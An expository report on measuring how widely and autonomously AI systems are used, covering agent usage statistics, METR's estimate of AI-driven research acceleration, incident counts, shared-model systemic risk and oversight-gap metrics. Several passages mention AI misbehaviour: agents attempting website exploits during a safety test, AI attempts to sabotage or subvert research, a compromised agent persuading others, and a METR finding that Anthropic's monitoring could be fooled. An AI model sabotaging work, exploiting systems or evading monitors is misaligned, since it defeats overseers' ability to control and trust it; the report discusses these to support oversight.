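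With only six cases, chosen because their outcomes are known, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. A later English target offers a partial check. In 2016 the government aimed to halve a group of bloodstream infections acquired in health care, most of them caused by *E. coli*, by 2021. Hospitals already had to report *E. coli* cases, and the government had again set a numerical target with a deadline. But total *E. coli* cases rose from about 32,300 in the year to March 2013 to 43,200 in the year to March 2019. About three-quarters of these infections begin outside hospital, often in the urinary tract, so hospital managers could prevent only some of them. A target seems to work better when the people responsible for meeting it can control the outcome.

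### How many warnings came to nothing?

People remember Rajan's speech because a crisis followed. To judge the officials who ignored a warning, one has to count the similar warnings that turned out to be wrong.

A February 2023 briefing to the Fed's board listed 722 banks with unrealised losses above half their capital, according to Digital Money Box's *Fed Reveals 722 Banks Reported Unrealized Losses Over 50% of Capital*. Five US banks failed that year. Even if all five were on the list, fewer than 1% of the listed banks failed. If an official had forced all 722 to raise capital, at least 717 could later have called it unnecessary. The Fed probably saved some of those banks when it began lending against bonds at their face value in March 2023, so the failure rate somewhat understates the danger.

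Measuring banks' reliance on uninsured deposits as well as their unrecognised losses would have shortened the list of vulnerable banks. Erica Jiang and colleagues calculated in 2023 that about 10% of US banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, but only 1% relied as heavily on uninsured deposits. Examiners already had both pieces of information. The Federal Reserve found that its internal reports had covered the relevant risks but not the possibility of a sudden rush of withdrawals. It also found that it was unclear how the reports had influenced supervision.

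Warnings in the other fields have a mixed record. Based on the rates in Drehmann and Yetman's study, only about one credit-gap warning in four is right. Fleming's best-known example described streptococci in a sore throat becoming resistant to penicillin, but the streptococci that usually cause bacterial sore throats still have not done so. In 2002 American doctors found *S. aureus* that fully resisted vancomycin, a drug they relied on against MRSA. Many feared that it would spread, but the United States recorded fewer than 20 cases over the next two decades.

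Thomas Peterson and colleagues reviewed climate papers published between 1965 and 1979 and found that 44 pointed to warming, 20 were neutral and seven pointed to cooling. By the late 1970s, a government could no longer reasonably claim that experts were evenly divided, though it could still argue about the size and cost of the problem.

### A buffer that officials may leave alone

The countercyclical capital buffer allows a more direct comparison of rules and discretion, because national authorities can depart from the Basel guide. Some have set their buffers above the guide's level, and others below it.

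| Place and period | What the guide suggested | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, from 2015 | The maximum, 2.5% | Raised the buffer in steps to 2.5% by 2019 |
| Canada, 2016 | The maximum | Left it at zero, but added a separate buffer for its largest banks in 2018 |
| China, 2016 | The maximum | Had no working buffer until 2020, then set it at zero |
| United Kingdom, 2017–2018 | Zero | Raised it to 1% |

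Only one of the three authorities with a high reading raised the buffer itself. These examples don't show how often authorities worldwide follow the guide, or prove that discretion failed. Neither Canada nor China had a banking crisis in the years that followed, although Chinese property developers began to default in 2021. The British decision gave banks capital they could use when the pandemic arrived, which a strict rule would not have done. The United States has never raised its buffer above zero.

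Who makes the decision seems to affect whether warnings lead to action. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found in 2020 that countries were more likely to use the buffer if they had a financial stability committee with stronger powers and fewer member agencies. The committees may not be the cause, because countries that choose them may already be more willing to restrain banks. But the result fits the earlier cases, where sharing responsibility made it easier to delay.

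Several authorities have since made the buffer depend less on a warning. Britain and Sweden now aim for a buffer of 2% in normal conditions and can lower it in a crisis. The burden of making the case has shifted from officials who want a higher buffer to those who want a lower one. Banks bear the cost even in quiet years, so this approach suits precautions cheap enough to keep in place all the time.

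## What is already measured about how widely and how independently AI is used?

In each case where officials were slow to act on a warning, somebody had at least measured the hazard. Measurements of AI use are much newer, and many come from the companies that sell AI. They concern two things. *AI autonomy* is how far AI systems act without human direction or review in actual use. *AI exposure* is how far activities depend on AI systems, and how hard it would be to do without them. AI companies have begun to publish figures on autonomy, but most of the evidence on exposure only shows who uses AI and for what.

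### A million actions by AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the most detailed public studies of agents in ordinary use. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other companies build products on its Claude models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but researchers could see only one action at a time. The study also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where researchers could follow a session from start to finish.

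In Claude Code, they timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic therefore thinks growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements contributed, along with better models. After mid-January the cutoff fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the newcomers alone could have caused the fall. Suppose one in 1,000 turns by existing users lasts over 45 minutes. If newcomers take as many turns and none lasts that long, the share drops to one in 2,000, and the cutoff falls even though existing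 users work as before. Turn length also depends on the model's speed, since a faster model needs fewer minutes for the same work.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments.

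The API sample gives a broader but less detailed picture.

| Apparent feature of the tool call | Share | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | 799,000 |
| A human involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| An irreversible action, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Claude classified the calls. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake the author of a message that an agent was moderating for someone directing the agent. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the data, though some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87%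 on the simplest.

Sampling by tool call gives more weight to work that takes many steps. If a coding job takes 500 calls and a refund takes five, the coding job counts 100 times as much. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, but its share of all agents in use could be smaller. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security tests. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few customers, so a dangerous new use could go unreported until enough customers adopted it.

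Finally, these figures are shares of a sample, not totals. If the irreversible share halved to 0.4% while the number of calls grew tenfold, agents would take five times as many irreversible actions as before.

### A new default that breaks the series

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. In August, independent research groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. More than half involved handing over consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

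The February figures on approval will be hard to update because the product has changed. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In August, Anthropic announced that an automated check would review actions by default for most individual and team plans, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it announced the same default for most other Claude apps.

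A new reading of the auto-approval rate would probably be much higher, even if users trusted Claude no more than before. Similarly, changing a breakpoint changes the count of resistant bacteria even if the bacteria stay the same. The meaning of the rate changes too. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did, so a fall in human approval could accompany an improvement in safety. Climate scientists would run the old and new instruments side by side, which here would mean keeping manual approval for a random group of users and comparing the errors that each method lets through.

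### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. If those agents take over improving AI, progress could speed up while people understand less of what is happening. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

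Anthropic calculated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The calculation used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI leads, completing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. None of the measured work had reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

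IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and organised them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The two models may share blind spots, and both are judging Claude's work. The method also depends on written records, so it may miss decisions made in conversation, such as two researchers choosing over lunch which idea to pursue.

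The jump from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates how much the typical task changed, because it counts only tasks that crossed one line. If 100 tasks all start at AL3 and 26 of them move up to AL4, the share that AI leads rises from zero to 26%, but the average level rises only from 3.0 to 3.26. Crossing that line still matters because people then supervise the work instead of doing it. But a series that began in February is weak evidence for forecasts such as Benjamin Todd's, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that AI could almost fully automate Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

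People see little of this work. In August, agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely try dangerous actions or that the monitor often misses them, and METR's researcher had already shown that someone could fool Anthropic's monitoring.

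OpenAI published its own figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

Agent hours measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends six hours on a problem adds twice as much to the total as one that solves it in three. OpenAI also estimated agents' success rate, which generally rose from January to July. This rate leaves out sessions whose outcome was unclear, and those may have gone worse than the rest. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning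 made up a very small part of what agents wrote.

One episode in the OpenAI data shows why totals are necessary. In August the company restricted its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, although anyone tracking Astra alone would have seen a large slowdown.

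The amount of code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled what each researcher gets done, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

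### An outside estimate with the evidence removed

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

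METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

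METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. The estimate also depends on how the index is spaced. If ten points near the top represent less real improvement than ten points lower down, part of the acceleration comes from the scale.

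Someone with access only to released models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and the old pace otherwise. The unreleased models rule that out. This matters for measurement because companies choose which models to release and when.

Readers can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The report also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An independent reading by people who saw the data is better evidence than a company's own summary, but nobody else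 can yet repeat it.

The findings also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". An estimate that could reasonably be 1.3 or 3 is a poor basis for deciding whether a company has crossed such a line.

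### How long a task can an AI system finish?

Figures on use can't show how much more autonomy people could give AI systems if they chose to. METR's *time horizon* is the best-known attempt to measure that. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then tests a model on them and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. In a simple version of the curve:

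odds of success = time horizon ÷ length of task

A model with a 16-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task. In this example, it has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is four hours. The actual ratio between the two horizons varies, because METR uses data to estimate how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the 80% figure is more useful to someone deciding how much work to hand over without review. The model would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

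The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the model runs. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, while the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because a model may finish five hours of human work in a few minutes, and METR's tests have no user interruptions or real consequences.

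Models soon became too capable for the tests to measure accurately. When the longest horizon had reached 12 hours, foxphilip warned in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was close to the most METR could measure. In April 2026, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. Anthropic has since cited a METR estimate of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of the measurable range. With only a lower bound, nobody can tell whether the next model is slightly better or twice as good.

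In January 2026, METR more than doubled its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but that is still too few to measure long time horizons precisely. If all 31 took ten hours and a model completed 24 of them, its success rate would be 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 92%. Under the simple formula, the best estimate of its horizon would be 34 hours, with a range of 17 to 117 hours. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive because METR has to find out how long people need for them. Timing three experts on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work.

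High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index.

### Counting users does not measure dependence

Official surveys give the broadest picture of who uses AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8.0% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. In 2025 the rate ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Eurostat samples from all businesses of that size, whichever AI products they buy, so it avoids the main bias of data from a single AI company.

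The wording of a survey can affect the reported rate of AI use as much as real growth does. The US Census Bureau asked businesses every two weeks whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and by autumn 2025 about 10% said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, which includes tasks such as marketing and accounting, and the figure rose to about 17%, mostly because the question had changed.

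Counting firms equally can also mislead. Suppose 90 firms have ten employees each and ten firms have 1,000 each. If only the large firms use AI, 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. A large firm's "yes" also doesn't show whether one department uses AI or all of them.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, gives more detail about tasks. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* describes an edition with data up to August 2025. Software then made up more than a third of use, and education had grown from about 9% to over 12% since the start of the year. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% a year before. That figure pools several editions and keeps counting a task once it has appeared in any of them, so it would keep rising even if some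 people stopped using Claude.

None of these figures measures how hard it would be for users to stop using AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to write birthday greetings and a clinic that uses one to sort urgent referrals both count as users. The amount of use doesn't measure dependence either. A translator who uses AI all day but could work without it tomorrow depends on it less than a company that uses it for one hour a month to run a payroll system that nobody on the staff understands.

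Outsiders can partly measure how concentrated AI use is, which is one part of exposure because a failure at a dominant supplier would affect many users at once. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts coding agents' contributions to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By December 1, it had attributed 225.8 million contributions to particular agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. The top three agents accounted for 94%.

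The true concentration could be quite different. Amplifying counts OpenAI's Codex by pull requests, which can each bundle many changes, but counts another agent by the checkpoints it saves after every prompt. The same 20 changes could therefore count as 20 for that agent and as one for Codex. The count also misses agents that don't sign their work and everything in private company code. Amplifying presents the figures as a sign of concentration, and they are too rough to give market shares. Still, the count needs no cooperation from the companies, so it is one of the few measures of AI use with some of the independence of an air sample.

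### Incident counts need a denominator

Counts of AI incidents seem to offer a direct measure of harm. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, up 56% from 149 the year before. That increase could have several causes, because

reported incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

The table starts with an invented year that has 150 reported incidents and shows four ways to reach 234, a rise of 56%.

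| What changed | Uses (millions) | Incidents per million uses | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 15 | 10% | 150 |
| More use | 156 | 15 | 10% | 234 |
| More dangerous systems | 100 | 23.4 | 10% | 234 |
| Better reporting | 100 | 15 | 15.6% | 234 |
| Safer systems, far more use | 312 | 7.5 | 10% | 234 |

In the last row, AI's harm per use has halved, but its total harm has risen by 56%. A person needs the rate per use to decide whether to use a system, and a government needs the total to decide how many investigators to hire.

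Journalists also report what is new or shocking, so the share of incidents that reach the database probably changes with public interest. Incidents can be reported only if someone notices them. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on agents that had attempted exploits on its website during another organisation's safety test. A website owner with poorer records might never have noticed the attempts.

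Driverless cars show what better data make possible. California requires companies that test them to report any collision involving injury, death or property damage within ten days, and to report each year how far the cars drove. Researchers can use the mileage to compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. In 2025 Waymo's researchers made this comparison for 56.7 million driverless miles in several cities, and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would. Waymo has an interest in the result, but much of the crash data is public, so others can dispute the calculation.

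Even then, the denominator has to match the incidents. The distance driven in California tests fell from roughly 9 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. One large company, Cruise, had stopped testing there, and commercial trips don't count as tests. If someone divided a steady number of collisions from all driverless cars by test miles alone, the cars would appear to have become twice as dangerous.

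A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee accurate reports either. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

AI agents have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile traveled. Anthropic can divide blocked actions by its billion agent decisions, but if a new model did the same job in half as many decisions and caused the same number of problems, it would look twice as dangerous per decision. Dividing by hours has a similar defect, because faster models finish sooner. Completed tasks would be a better denominator for comparing models, although someone would first have to define what counts as one task.

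### The uses that nobody counts

The most detailed figures on autonomy come from Anthropic's customers and from research staff at two companies. They may not apply to people who use other companies' agents, which have different default settings and do different work. Programmers can test code before using it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch than in law or medicine, so oversight habits learned in programming could be a poor guide to those fields.

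Anthropic also has no reliable way to tell which API requests from a customer's agent belong to the same session, so it doesn't know how long these agents run or whether individually harmless steps add up to something harmful. The customer may know, but if it combines models from several suppliers, no single supplier has the whole record.

Use of open-weight models is even harder to track, because anyone with suitable computers can download the published parameters and run a copy without sending data back to the developer. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data, since one company might download a model once and serve a million people with it, and a thousand hobbyists might download it and never run it. Legally requiring developers to report usage would not help, because they don't have the information. Surveys of businesses or data from cloud computing companies could provide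 some of it, with some loss of privacy.

The biggest gap in measuring exposure is *fallback capacity*, the ability to carry on if an AI system fails or becomes unavailable. Researchers can study it when access stops suddenly. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine work. People could get around the block, and the tools of 2023 did far less than today's agents, so neither result shows what an outage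 would do now.

Skills may also fade while a system is working well. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study compared different patients in different months, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The fall could be measured only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI. A hospital that used AI every time could not tell how well its doctors would work without it.

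## What would an aggregate measure of AI exposure and autonomy have to record?

Companies publish figures on users, agent hours and blocked actions, but nobody can add these up to work out how much would stop if an AI model failed, or how many serious actions AI systems take unsupervised. That would require several quantities that few organisations record. An invented national health service whose hospitals receive 20,000 referrals a day can illustrate them.

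### How much would stop if a model failed?

A measure of exposure would first have to record the share of work that passes through AI, counted by task rather than by user. If AI sorts 60% of 20,000 daily referrals by urgency, 12,000 patients a day depend on it, however many hospitals that involves.

The damage from a failure also depends on how much of that work relies on one supplier. Suppose four companies each sell software that handles a quarter of the sorting, and two of them built their products on the same model. A fault in that model stops half of the sorting, but a list of the four suppliers would not show this dependence. A useful record therefore has to identify the underlying model, and preferably the cloud company that runs it. Hospitals may not know which model or cloud company their software uses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes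 a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, a regulated organisation uses the result, and nobody fully understands how the system works.

The cost of a failure also depends on how long the hospitals need to restore the service without AI. If staff take over the sorting at a steady pace until they can handle all of it, then

delayed referrals = referrals a day × share sorted by AI × share of that on the failed model × days to recover ÷ 2

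If the hospitals take five days to recover, the failure delays 20,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15,000 referrals, compared with 1,500 if they take half a day. A survey that records only who uses AI and which product they bought can't distinguish the two cases.

Managers who have never lost the system can only guess at the recovery time, so a hospital would have to switch the software off for a few hours and measure it. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told members of parliament that British financial regulators already expect some disruption and ask how firms would recover and stay within their "impact tolerances" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Hospitals would have to repeat the test, because staff who no longer sort referrals may gradually lose the skill.

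### What agents do, and what they are allowed to do

Suppose AI agents in the same health service also book appointments, write to patients and update records. The table shows their activity in each of two years.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 10 million | 100 million |
| Share without human review | 5% | 2% |
| Actions without review | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Actions with review | 9.5 million | 98 million |

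The number of unreviewed actions has quadrupled, and the share would have had to fall to 0.5% to keep that number constant. An official who saw only the second row would conclude that oversight had improved.

The last row is hard to believe. If a review takes 30 seconds, 9.5 million reviews would occupy about 9,900 people for eight hours a day, and 98 million would occupy about 102,000. Unless the service has added about 92,000 reviewers, either people are spending much less time on each action or software is doing most of the reviewing. The measure also has to record who or what reviewed each action and how long the review took.

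Most unreviewed actions do little damage even when they go wrong, so a count should distinguish those that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The *blast radius* is how far the damage reaches, such as the number of patients affected. Severity is the size of the damage times the fraction that remains after attempted repairs. If staff notice 90% of wrongly cancelled appointments and repair 80% of the damage from those, they repair 72% of the total damage and 28% remains. If an agent sends a patient's file to a stranger, nobody can take it back, and all of the damage remains.

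The chance that a task includes a harmful action grows with the task's length. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a 500-step task has a 4.9% chance of including at least one harmful step (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). A count of completed tasks would not reflect the added risk as agents take on longer tasks.

Nobody yet knows these probabilities well enough to calculate a reliable total. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve who write in a personal capacity, describe their numbers as illustrative and say the central open problem is estimating them from real use. Until researchers solve it, a separate count of irreversible actions is more useful than a weighted sum. If the 2 million unreviewed actions include 10,000 that nobody can undo, readers can decide how much worse those are.

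Past actions are also an incomplete guide to what agents could do when something goes wrong. Banks face the same problem with credit lines, which customers may leave untouched for years and then use all at once in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that unused permissions can likewise become active under stress. Suppose the agents at each of two hospitals cancelled 100 appointments last month. One hospital's agents can cancel at most ten a day without approval, while the other's can cancel every appointment in the calendar. The record of actions is the same, but a faulty update or a hacker could do far more damage at the second hospital.

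A measure of autonomy needs a list of what agents may do without asking for approval. The list can understate their autonomy, because a rule that requires approval barely limits agents if managers approve everything.

### When one fault reaches every agent

Adding up the risk at each hospital would fairly represent the risk to the whole health service only if the hospitals' systems failed independently. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. On average, one agent fails per week. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same week is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still one a week, but each week there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once, which would happen about once every two years.

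Nagaraj and Lee argue that this makes shared models a source of systemic risk. Banks limit the damage from a few defaults by lending to many borrowers, but adding more agents built on the same model gives no such protection against a fault in that model. In their calculations, the average loss per agent in the worst cases stays above a certain level however many agents there are.

Using different models helps prevent agents from all making the same mistake, but it may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents increasingly read one another's output, and if they rely on each other more under stress, they may still fail together. A compromised agent could also persuade others in ordinary language, without any technical connection that a security team could cut. Reed and colleagues add that agents trained on overlapping data may arrive at the same strategy, and in a financial market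 they could all sell at once. Competition law is of little use against this because the firms using the agents haven't colluded.

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest conclusion is that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm across a whole system. Only prevention can, for example by taking a dangerous permission away from agents or limiting how many organisations depend on one model. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. This is realistic for an agent that acts within seconds, but less so where a person must approve the action first. The conclusion therefore supports recording permissions and shared models more strongly than it supports giving up on monitoring.

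A shared model has an advantage because its developer can fix a fault for every user at once. A measure should therefore record how much work depends on each model without assuming that using a variety of models is always safer.

### Can the people in charge keep up?

The oversight AI systems need can grow faster than people's ability to provide it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company may have the capacity to check its agents' work and still not do it, because checking costs money and slows people down.

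Chan and colleagues study AI companies that use AI to do their own research, where automation could either widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more code and experiments than people can read, and companies may employ fewer researchers who could check them. Researchers who no longer work with the code themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents leave much fuller records than human colleagues do, and a company can monitor them constantly, which employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to find out whether automation widens or narrows the gap.

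| Type | What the metrics cover | Suggested for confidential reports to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments (5) | AI's performance on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage work; misbehaviour in tests; the computing needed for a given performance | None |
| Surveys (2) | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
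| Operations (3) | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by level of review; AI's attempts to subvert real research | Attempts to subvert research |
| Organisation (4) | Number and performance of researchers; how computing is divided; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | How computing is divided; computing's share of spending |

The confidential reports could give totals for the whole industry. The four metrics suit this because competitors could learn a lot from each company's figures. However, they don't include the permission list, which a government would need in order to find out what agents could do in an emergency.

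A record of defects would come closest to measuring the oversight gap. A company would randomly sample its agents' code and analyses, note how carefully someone had reviewed each piece, and record any defects found then or later. If defects became more common while review stayed equally careful, the work would need more oversight than before. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a defect and what counts as a review, since a review could be anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

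Some of the other metrics are easy to calculate but ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on the rest of its research budget, so computing's share is 60%. If chip prices rise by half, the share rises to 69% although AI is doing no more of the work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI played a larger part in major decisions and defects also became more common, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone.

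They also admit that many of the metrics are lagging indicators and that companies could understate automation to avoid regulation. Independent researchers could check some figures, as they already do for benchmark scores.

Many organizations other than AI companies can also test whether people notice errors. The health service could plant 1,000 known mistakes among its agents' actions. If reviewers checked 95% of actions last year and caught 80% of the mistakes in them, then checked 98% this year but caught only 60%, the share of all mistakes they caught would have fallen from 76% to 59%.

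How well managers understand the AI they use is harder to measure. Mutton told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of managers in a survey of financial firms felt they fully understood their AI models. The managers were judging their own understanding, so the true figure could be lower. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers a later, fourth round of the survey, which the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms' conduct. They repeat it only every two years, and firms may replace their models several times between rounds.

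### At what point should the work stop?

People can know that the oversight gap has grown without knowing what to do about it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) ask what value of Chan and colleagues' metrics would mean that the risk is excessive. Neither Chan and colleagues' proposal nor the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish include such a value.

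Their alternative is to examine people in a *comprehension audit*. An independent auditor picks an experiment or a change to an AI system and calls in the responsible staff at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find documents, but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone understands each important part. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that fully.

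If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team filled the gap in its knowledge. If the team failed repeatedly, it would temporarily lose its authority to release anything. Employees would not be punished for failing, because fear would encourage them to bluff.

Auditors could examine a random sample of projects rather than all of them. If a share f of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one requires 17 audits if 25% of projects would fail, and 90 audits if 5% would.

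Audits also require judgement. At a 5% failure rate, 17 audits would turn up at least one failure 58% of the time. A single failure therefore doesn't show whether a company has a few weak spots or has lost track of its work, so someone has to decide how many failures are too many. Auditors also have to decide what counts as adequate understanding. No AI company has tried the method, but it has an advantage over a list of metrics because it sets a consequence in advance and attaches it to work that the company can pause.

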